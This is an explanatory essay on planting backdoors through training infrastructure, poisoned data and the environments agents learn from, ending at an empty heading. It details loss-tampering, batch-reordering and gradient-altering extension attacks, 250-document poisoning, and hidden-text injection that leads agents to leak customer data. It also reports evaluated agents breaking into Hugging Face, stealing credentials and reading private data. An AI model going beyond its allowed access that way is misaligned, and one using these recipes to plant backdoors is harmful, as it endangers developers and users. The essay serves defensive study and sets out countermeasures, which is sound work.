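In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a notice that its models had acted inside Hugging Face's network during an evaluation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and concluded that they had been looking for solutions to the test.

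The agents got in through a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it exploited weaknesses in the software for processing uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Software that loads a dataset may follow instructions contained in it, although people usually think of datasets as passive material. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that dataset processing gets as little security scrutiny as build functions, "which is almost none".

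Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host on the site. It also said it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. It published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, says that the agents had gained permission to change code in Hugging Face's software supply chain. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published images and packages matched their expected hashes.

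The agents read data they had no right to see. Dubach reports that this included one internal database and five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had written to the database, at least from the machines it examined. Dubach warns against drawing broader conclusions from such findings, since the absence of a malicious release doesn't mean the agents couldn't have made one.

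Hugging Face's investigation found unauthorized access to datasets but no altered models or datasets. The evidence against tampering is strongest for the images and packages, because the company could compare their hashes with known values. In its first disclosure, the company didn't explain how it checked the much larger collection of models and datasets uploaded by users. The intrusion affected a site that stores and distributes models, and none of these accounts describes interference with the training of a frontier model.

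### The absence of a confirmed backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to spend more on preventing backdoors planted through training infrastructure, so they had good reason to cite one if they knew of one. Their example of an attack that has already happened is DeepSeek R1, which involved at most public text rather than training infrastructure.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because victims dislike admitting that their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to publicize their attacks. Banerjee makes a similar point about sabotage by governments, where the public never hears about the most successful operations.

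A backdoor in a model could also be harder to discover than the attacks on LiteLLM and SolarWinds, because the developer might have no readable code or unusual network traffic to investigate.

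## How can training software plant a backdoor when the data are clean?

Training software can plant a backdoor by changing the loss, the selection and order of the training examples, or the gradients. All three methods have worked in experiments, mostly on small image models. Two of the attacks leave the stored dataset unchanged, but the newest, a malicious software extension called AiSPY, needs one poisoned example in it. Ordinary data poisoning would need far more.

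### A hidden second task in the loss

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who can change only the code that calculates the loss, for example by contributing to an open-source library. The attacker knows the general task, such as recognising objects in photographs, and roughly which kinds of model the victim might use. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, watches the code run or accesses the finished model.

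Training code normally calculates the loss on a batch, a small group of examples that the model processes together. The tampered code also measures how well the model performs a second task and returns a weighted sum:

ℓ = α₀ ℓ_main + α₁ ℓ_backdoor

Here ℓ_main is the ordinary loss on the declared task. To get ℓ_backdoor, the code copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger, replaces the correct answers with the attacker's, and measures how far the model is from giving those answers. The coefficients α₀ and α₁ set the importance of each task and add up to 1. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also describe an optional third term, meant to make the backdoor harder to detect.)

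Suppose the main loss is 0.4, the backdoor loss is 2.0, and their coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3. The code returns the weighted sum, 0.28 + 0.60 = 0.88. The optimiser then adjusts the model to lower this total, which it can do by improving the model at either task. Someone who sees only the total can't tell that most of it came from the backdoor loss.

The attacker doesn't need to see the data because the code makes the triggered examples in memory from whatever data the victim supplies. A rule such as "add this mark and change the label to 'hen'" works on any collection of photographs. But the attacker has to balance the backdoor against the model's intended task. If the backdoor's coefficient, α₁, is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will perform poorly on its intended task. An attacker who never sees the results can't adjust the coefficients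 by trial and error, so the tampered code calculates them during training from the gradients of the two losses.

This automatic balancing may not matter much for simple backdoors. In a test with two backdoors in one model, it gave 96.0% accuracy on the main task, compared with 94.5% when the attackers gave every loss the same coefficient. Both backdoors worked more than 93% of the time with either method.

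The table compares clean and backdoored models in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments. Backdoor accuracy is how often a model gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present.

| Model's declared task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Main accuracy, clean and backdoored | Backdoor accuracy, clean and backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects, trained from scratch | Nine pixels | Answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
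| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognise objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.7% | 0%, 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Either of two pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 10% (add) or 1% (multiply), 95% |
| Count faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Call the review positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

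The number reader is quite close to the invoice model. Given an image of 73 and the right trigger, it answered 10 (7 + 3) or 21 (7 × 3). A company that tested it on ordinary numbers would have seen slightly better accuracy than before. In the film-review experiment, the attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger, because any review that mentions the director activates the backdoor. The face-counting result is the weakest, but a people counter that identifies particular individuals 62% of the time would still be a serious breach of privacy.

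In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of an altered loss to language models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They used tampered model code to make the models memorise secrets from a company's fine-tuning data.

### Genuine examples in a chosen order

Training software usually shuffles the examples before dividing them into batches. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker who controls this step can damage or backdoor a model without altering any example. The malicious code could be in the operating system, the storage system or the software that draws the random samples. In the white-box version, the attacker can calculate the target model's loss directly. In the black-box version, they can't see the model, so they train a smaller stand-in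 on the same batches and use its losses as estimates.

The order of training examples matters because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Suppose a model has a single weight, now 0.5, and two training examples. Example A pulls the weight towards 0, and example B pulls it towards 1. The gradient is the weight's distance from the target and the step size is 0.5, so each update moves the weight halfway to the target.

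| Order | Starting weight | After one example | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The same two examples, each used once, give different models depending on their order. The difference between the final weights here is the square of the step size, so with a more realistic step size of 0.01 they would differ by only 0.0001. Shumailov and colleagues derive that in real models, too, batch order first matters in a term multiplied by the square of the step size. One swap therefore has very little effect, but an attacker who arranges thousands of batches can make the small effects add up.

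They first used reordering for sabotage. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, changing the order of whole batches cut test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Moving individual examples between batches was much more destructive. The model reached its best accuracy, 26% to 31%, during the first pass through the data, while the attack code was still only collecting examples. After that it did little better than guessing. Results on text were less consistent. For a model that sorts news articles, reordering whole batches made almost no difference, but moving examples between batches reduced accuracy from 90.9% to as little as 56.5%.

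Developers would notice a model that can only guess. A backdoor is harder to see, but planting one took more than reordering. The attack code calculates the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, then searches for a batch of genuine images with a similar gradient:

∇L(genuine examples) ≈ ∇L(triggered examples)

The optimiser uses only the gradient, so it makes nearly the same update as it would with the triggered images. The attacker builds such batches by repeating some genuine examples and leaving others out, so a log of how often the training code used each example might expose the attack.

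Shumailov and colleagues trained an image model normally on CIFAR-10 for ten passes, then supplied the chosen batches. One trigger was a flag-like pattern over the whole image. The white-box attack made the model give the attacker's answer for 91% of images with this trigger (standard deviation 13 points across target categories). The best black-box result was 68% (standard deviation 19 points). Ordinary data poisoning, which places triggered images in the dataset, achieved over 99%.

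The attack barely worked with the other trigger, a set of nine white lines. The white-box version succeeded for 22% to 34% of images and the black-box version for 16% to 18%, while an untouched model gives the attacker's answer about 10% of the time by chance. Both triggers were large, changing the image as much as altering 30% of it would, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed only one pixel. An attacker who could change the loss code would probably do that instead. Choosing the batches makes more sense for someone who controls only the storage or the sampling software.

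Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their data order came from. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) later described a backdoor in the random-number generator used by diffusion models, which generate images.

### An extension that changes the gradients

Many training runtimes accept extensions written by outsiders, because no runtime can support every kind of processor on its own. For speed, these extensions work directly on the numbers in memory instead of on copies. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built AiSPY to show what a malicious extension could do with this access. In their scenario, the training script and the model code contain nothing malicious. A developer installs a package advertised as speeding up training, and it runs with the developer's ordinary permissions.

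AiSPY acts after the software calculates the gradients and before the optimiser uses them, so it can alter gradients that uncompromised code calculated correctly. It can also read the values passing through memory and adjust its behaviour based on them, whereas the blind attack follows instructions the attacker had to write in advance.

The backdoor also needs an attacker outside the company, who agrees on a secret with the extension's author and gets at least one poisoned example into the training data. The attacker and the author could be the same person. The example contains the trigger, the wrong label and a faint mark that the extension can recognise. When the extension finds the mark, it repeatedly feeds the example to the model and enlarges the example's gradient. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by giving the deployed model an input that contains the trigger.

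Ordinary poisoning of this kind typically needs 5% to 10% of the training examples, according to Rahaman and colleagues, while a realistic attacker controls less than 0.1% of public data. With their settings, AiSPY multiplies the influence of a single example by 1,000. They say the example then counts for 20% of the training data. That looks too high for CIFAR-10, where one of the 50,000 training images is 0.002% of the data and 1,000 times that is 2%.

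They tested two triggers on ResNet-18, a small image model: a visible white square and a slight warping of the whole image. The table shows the share of triggered images that the model, after training on one marked example, misclassified as the attacker wanted.

| Dataset | Square, without AiSPY | Square, with AiSPY | Warping, without AiSPY | Warping, with AiSPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
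| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Rahaman and colleagues state that one marked sample gave over 97% attack success on all three datasets, but their detailed results support this only for CIFAR-10. Success on the other two datasets was between 92% and 96%, which is still very high for a single sample.

These results came from a Python script that imitated the extension. The researchers then built AiSPY into ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's software for training and running models, and got almost the same success rates (97.1%, 94.8% and 92.8%). They ran the script and the extension from the same partly trained model, with the same data order, random seed and poisoned samples, so the second test isn't an independent replication. It does show that a real extension can carry out the attack.

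How much an extension can access depends on the framework. In ONNX Runtime's training software, an extension can read and write gradients just before the optimiser uses them. PyTorch gives hardware extensions less access, although other code in the same program can reach gradients through documented hooks, which let developers run their own functions at certain points. In TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, a custom extension receives only the inputs to its own operation. The backdoor results come from ONNX Runtime, which gives extensions the most access of the three.

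An attacker may not need a special extension, though. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, showed that a Python package can read and overwrite variables in the program that loads it, including variables the program never passed to it. They used this to weaken models' defences against hostile inputs. They counted 305 direct and transitive dependencies for transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, compared with 14 for Requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. Not every training run loads all 305, but any compromised package it loads gets this access.

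Gao and colleagues also examined whether this exposure makes machine-learning developers more careful. With a language model's help, they analysed security discussions in 50 popular machine-learning projects on GitHub and 50 other popular projects. Developers in the two groups showed about the same awareness of supply-chain risks. Within the machine-learning group, developers of basic frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow showed less awareness than developers of the applications built on them.

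### From small models to large language models

The basic mechanism applies to language models too, because training them also involves a loss, gradients and an optimiser. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review model was a small language model with 82 million weights.

In another use of AiSPY, Rahaman and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion weights. Near the end of training, the extension added question-and-answer pairs to the data in memory. The finished models answered certain harmless-looking questions with code words that revealed the developer's private training settings, such as the step size. An outsider who knew the code, but had placed nothing in the training data, recovered every setting correctly in all 19 combinations of model and dataset. The backdoor survived five passes of further training on clean text and started to weaken only after ten.

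None of these experiments tampered with the pretraining of a large language model, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is an easier target because it uses much less data. In the code-word experiment, the added pairs made up 5% to 15% of the training text, and an attacker would have trouble adding that much to a pretraining run unnoticed. Large training runs also divide the work among thousands of processors, so a single copy of an extension could reach only part of it. This may not be much of an obstacle if the company installs the same compromised package on every machine.

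Data ordering is the hardest of the three attacks to extend to pretraining. Shumailov and colleagues' code collects the examples during the first pass through the data and rearranges them in later passes, but developers often train large language models on most of their text only once. Pretraining also uses much bigger batches, and in the flag-pattern experiment, white-box success fell from 91% to 69% when the batch size rose from 32 to 128. Shumailov and colleagues expect larger datasets to help the attacker, who would have more genuine examples to choose from, but they didn't test this on a dataset close to the size of a language model's.

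The hidden behaviour in all these experiments is also simple. The image models had to choose one wrong label, and the language models had to attach a fixed word to a fixed question. A coding model that inserts exploitable bugs only into American software would have to recognise such software and write a different convincing bug each time. These experiments are good evidence that compromised training software can plant simple backdoors, but they provide much less evidence about whether an attacker could plant a sophisticated one in a frontier model, or how much effort it would take.

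### Code review, restricted extensions and clean comparisons

Code review works best against an altered loss, because a reviewer can find the extra task in the source code. Automated tests could help, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub checked only the shape of the loss (whether it was a single number, for instance), not its value. A better test would use an example for which the correct loss is known. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, the standard loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. A test that checks for this value would fail if the code had added a backdoor loss, provided the malicious code was active during the test.

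Review is less useful for extensions and other dependencies, because there may be hundreds of them and the installed package may not match its public source, as happened with LiteLLM in March 2026. Gao and colleagues add that a change can look harmless in an ordinary security review and still weaken a model, so at least some reviewers need to understand machine learning.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also proposed checking the computational graph, a record of the operations that lead from the input to the loss. Their hidden task needs an extra pass through the model, which adds operations to the graph. An expert would inspect and sign the correct graph once, and the training software would compare it with the actual graph at every step. The extra pass also takes time and memory, but a team would notice this only if it knew how much of each that model's training normally uses on its own hardware.

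The graph check works only if the attacker has changed nothing but the loss code, so it would not stop AiSPY. The check is also hard to extend to the runtime, which merges and rearranges the requested operations to make them faster. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the result depends on the software version, the settings and the processor, so there is no standard version to compare it with.

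A company would deal with AiSPY more directly by turning off extension interfaces it doesn't use and allowing only approved packages. The invoice company could probably train its model without any third-party extensions, but a company with unusual processors may need them. A valid signature on an approved package doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

Rahaman and colleagues suggest that runtimes should also limit what each approved extension can read and change. An extension that only speeds up multiplication might not be allowed to change the gradients. They have not built such a system, and they expect it to be difficult because legitimate extensions perform many of the same operations as AiSPY. Giving extensions copies of the data instead of direct access would be safer but would lose much of the speed that people install them for.

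They also suggest repeating a sample of training steps on an independent system. If both systems start with the same weights, examples and settings, they should produce almost the same new weights. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01 became 0.48. An extension that multiplied the gradient by five would make it 0.40, a far larger difference than rounding would normally cause in one step. Smaller changes, spread over many steps, would be harder to distinguish from rounding. The second system must also be free of the compromised package, just as diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler that doesn't share the suspect compiler's tampering.

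Repeating the calculation would not expose a data-ordering attack, because every update is correct for the batch the model received. The independent system would also have to choose the batch itself, using the recorded random seed and the original dataset. If its batch differed from the one used in training, the developers would know that something had interfered with the selection.

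## Can poisoned data or an upstream model corrupt the next model?

In several experiments, researchers planted simple backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data, without access to the developer's training software. In one set, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model size tested. Models also produce more and more of the data and code that go into other models, and researchers have shown that some kinds of corruption pass from one model to the next. This transfer is much less reliable than the copying in Thompson's compiler, and nobody appears to have shown a model deliberately passing a hidden goal to its successor.

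### Expired domains and timed edits

Many of the largest image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and developers download the images themselves, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy them. The new owner can put a different image at the old address without changing the published list.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated what this would have cost at the time. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of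 a dataset, though some of them let the attacker change the captions too, which the owner of a domain can't do.

Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. The copying process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed a malicious edit to appear just before the process reached the page. The copy would then keep the malicious text even after editors removed it from the live site. Without this timing, the edit would probably be gone before the page was copied, because editors usually remove vandalism within minutes.

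To prevent the first attack, maintainers can publish a hash of every image along with its address. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, so the 2023 prices are out of date. But a hash check also rejects images that a website has merely resized or saved in another format, and it accepts an image that was already malicious when the maintainers listed it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying pages in a random order, or waiting long enough for editors to undo bad changes.

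### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. Earlier research usually expressed the attacker's task as a share. If the share is what matters, large language models should be fairly safe, because bigger models train on more text and a fixed share soon becomes an impractical amount to poison.

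The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated each combination three times. They trained 72 models in total, including some with half or double the standard amount of text.

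The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a string of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it immediately after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, for example, often can't be measured until the model has been trained further to follow instructions.

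Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text had visibly deteriorated. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

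The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to affect the largest model as much as 250 affected the smallest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models offset the extra clean text by learning from fewer examples.

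Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

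These amounts are tiny compared with what an outsider might be able to plant. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. The amounts are also far below the 5% to 10% that Rahaman and colleagues gave for ordinary poisoning. That range may be reasonable for small image models, but it doesn't hold for the language models here.

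The result is much weaker evidence about sophisticated attacks. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have, because the model only has to stop doing what it normally does. Switching languages and dropping a refusal are more useful to an attacker, but both still use abilities the model already has. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions only in certain contexts, would need more documents, and they leave that to future work. They placed the documents in the dataset themselves, so they didn't test whether a developer's filters would have removed them. They also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. The largest model they trained had 13 billion weights, and the number of documents needed may not stay constant for much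 larger models.

### Demonstrations from a misled teacher

Developers often train a small, cheap model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. Distillation is a popular way to make agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools or browsing websites, because paying people to demonstrate thousands of tasks is expensive.

Suppose the invoice company wants an agent that collects invoices from its suppliers' websites. It has a powerful model do the job for a week, records every step, and fine-tunes a cheaper model on the recordings. One supplier's page contains hidden text instructing AI agents to send the customer's details to another server. If the powerful model sometimes follows those instructions, some of the recordings will show an agent reading the text and leaking data. The cheaper model will learn to do the same, even though the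 attacker never accessed the company's dataset.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) call this environment poisoning. They tested it in two settings. In τ-Bench, agents use tools to handle customer-service requests, and the malicious text came from a compromised tool. In WebArena, agents browse realistic websites, and the text was hidden in the pages. Other models checked the recordings from the web experiment and kept only those that made sense as attempts at a task, but more than a thousand tainted recordings still ended up in the training data.

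| | Tool use (τ-Bench) | Web browsing (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Tainted examples in the student's training data | 200 of about 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Student obeyed the malicious text before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Student obeyed the malicious text after fine-tuning | 100% | 92% |

The middle row matters because the trigger here was the malicious text itself, and models sometimes follow such text without any poisoning. The attack therefore made an existing weakness much worse. Some of the increase may also come from fine-tuning in general, which made the students better at carrying out tasks. Before fine-tuning, the web student completed fewer than 1% of its ordinary tasks.

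Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned the training data directly to plant a separate trigger that looked harmless. In the tool-use setting, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time, and 100 worked 97% of the time. The web setting needed at least 225 examples for any effect. These numbers are of the same order as the 250 documents in pretraining, but they don't give defenders a safe limit, because the threshold depended on the task and the success rate rose sharply within a few dozen examples.

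Removing only some of the tainted recordings might therefore not be enough. In the web experiment, the best of four screening tools flagged 69% of the tainted recordings, so removing those would have left nearly 400.

### Backdoors in a base model

A company that downloads a backdoored base model may not remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the tool-use backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. The web backdoor worked every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection that the researchers had poisoned. Both starting models were trained on very heavily poisoned data (50% and 25% of the examples), so a more lightly poisoned model might recover more easily.

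They got a similar result with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This time they started from a model trained on data that was 5% poisoned. Three passes of practice on clean tasks raised its success rate from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model finished the task, so training didn't discourage it from leaking a customer's data while doing so.

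Distillation is less likely than fine-tuning to pass on a backdoor. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models don't reliably pass from a teacher to a student. A student learns from the teacher's behaviour on the training text, so if the trigger hardly ever appears there, the student has little chance to learn how the teacher responds to it. An attacker can build a backdoor that does transfer, but has to design it for that purpose. A company that distils its own student from a downloaded teacher therefore has some protection against an ordinary backdoor.

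### Subliminal learning

A tainted demonstration contains the bad behaviour, so a careful reader could in principle find it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer they called subliminal learning, in which the data has no visible connection with what the student model learns.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard subliminal-learning experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than before. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar example with owls, in which the student also mentions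 owls in answers to everyday questions.

In these experiments the student starts from the same base model as the teacher, and Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on this. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument in a simple form. Let θ₀ be the weights of the shared base model. The teacher's weights are

θ_T = θ₀ + εd,

where d is the direction in which the teacher moved when it acquired the preference, with length 1, and ε is how far it moved. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student from θ₀ by some small amount u. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

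|u|² − 2ε(u · d).

The term u · d is positive if the student's update points at least partly toward the teacher. If the update is also small enough, the whole expression is negative and the student ends up closer to the teacher.

Suppose a teacher and a student start as identical models with two weights, both 0.50. Training the teacher to love cats changes its first weight to 0.60. The student then trains on numbers the teacher generated, which changes its weights to 0.52 and 0.53. Its squared distance from the teacher falls from 0.0100 to 0.0073 (0.08² + 0.03²). The student has moved slightly towards loving cats, although its larger change was to the second weight, which the teacher's training on cats didn't affect.

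The shared starting point matters because the same change to the weights has different effects in different models. If the student had started from other weights, raising its first weight might have affected its arithmetic or its spelling. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights.

More recent experiments show that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose creators had varied the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the results for the Pythia models, which have 160 million weights. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more likely the student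 was to name the teacher's animal, counting only runs that beat every control.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers and generated random lists with the same frequencies. Students trained on these lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in a second family, OLMo. At least part of the signal is therefore a statistical pattern that a computer could measure, though a person reading the lists would see only numbers.

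Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also usually required the same opening instructions in training and testing. One student model named wolves in 98% of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in about 1% under different ones. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. The difference may be because Nief and colleagues mainly used larger models that developers had already trained for conversation.

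A fondness for wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two other groups that transferred misaligned behaviour in the same way. The method currently looks poorly suited to attacks, because an attacker would need to know the student's base model and would have little control over the strength of the effect. It is more worrying when a company fine-tunes successive versions from the same base model and trains each on text written by the last, because the versions share a starting point. A model pretrained from new random weights would not share that starting point and, on present evidence, should be much less affected.

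### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A coding agent is a language model plus the software that gives it instructions and tools. Some research agents improve themselves by attempting a benchmark (a set of test tasks), studying the record of what went wrong, rewriting that software, and trying again. The language model stays the same throughout. Each version of the agent writes the next, much as each version of a compiler compiles the next.

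In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Roesner and Kohno tested whether an attacker could corrupt a self-improving agent by supplying only the benchmark. They used three agents from recent research: the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents.

Roesner and Kohno's main benchmark concerned HTTPS certificates. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, it normally checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the real site. A program that skips this check still works, but someone who controls the network can impersonate the site and read or alter the data. The benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching a web page. The test servers had certificates that a careful program would reject, so an agent could pass only by turning the check off. That can be reasonable on a private test server, so the tasks didn't look malicious.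 A clean version had the same tasks with valid certificates.

After several generations, the researchers gave each agent ten ordinary tasks that involved public websites with valid certificates and did not suggest turning off certificate checking. Each agent attempted every task three times, producing 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents had both written themselves an instruction to disable the check, and in every run on the poisoned benchmark, all 30 solutions disabled it. SICA did this with two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents trained on the clean benchmark wrote safe code every time.

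The flaw also appeared in larger tasks where HTTPS was incidental, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. Across the three systems, at least 10 of 15 solutions turned off the check.

SICA's three language-model reviewers, which examine each proposed change to the agent, approved the unsafe instruction. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent described the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a safer one, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer to reject security problems. It accepted the change in the first generation, on the grounds that the tests required it, and rejected it in the next. The final agent wrote safe code on all the ordinary tasks.

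### Persistence and failures

Roesner and Kohno then let one corrupted agent from each system continue improving itself on other benchmarks. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks disabled the certificate check.

| Benchmark used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (changed prompt) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the corrupted agent) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
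| Clean certificate tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks, plus one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks had almost no effect because an agent could pass them with the check on or off. The general security benchmark was no more effective, partly because its certificate task didn't mention HTTPS. Agents often used the corrupted instructions and tools only when a task mentioned it. A benchmark designed around the known flaw worked well, but it removed the unsafe instruction completely only from Hyperagents. SICA kept a weaker version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its unsafe tool alongside a new safe one. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write such a benchmark.

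The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after Roesner and Kohno changed one of its internal prompts. The agent was originally prompted to improve its general abilities and avoid solutions to particular tasks. In early tests with that prompt, it responded to the poisoned benchmark by improving how it tested and edited code, and never built a tool that wrote unsafe code. Roesner and Kohno then replaced parts of the prompt with text encouraging it to build tools that produce reusable code. They state that a real attacker couldn't have made this change, so the results for this agent show how the attack could work, not that the published system is vulnerable.

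Even with the changed prompt, the outcome depended on the language model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool in one of two runs but never used it on the ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built only tools that were safe by default, but it wrote unsafe code every time in SICA and Hyperagents. A model's good behaviour in one agent is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Of the first five flaws they tried, only the certificate flaw worked consistently. Three failed in early tests on the changed Darwin Gödel Machine: leaving out an access check, running untrusted text as code, and failing to check where a web address redirects. In some cases the model already wrote the flaw without any poisoning, and in others it proposed a safe tool even after seeing the unsafe code. The fourth was a backdoor that released every record in a collection when a request contained a particular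 keyword. It appeared in 12 of 30 solutions in one run and didn't carry over to the ordinary tasks in any other.

Using the lessons from these failures, they found two more flaws that partly worked. In the first, the three agents skipped the signature check on a common format for login data in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions. In the second, they loaded configuration files unsafely in 30, 9 and 23 of 30 solutions, although SICA and Hyperagents used a less dangerous variant. The successful flaws had two advantages over a custom backdoor. They were all familiar pieces of code that the models could already write but normally avoided, and they caused no visible failure on ordinary tasks.

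### The comparison with Thompson's compiler

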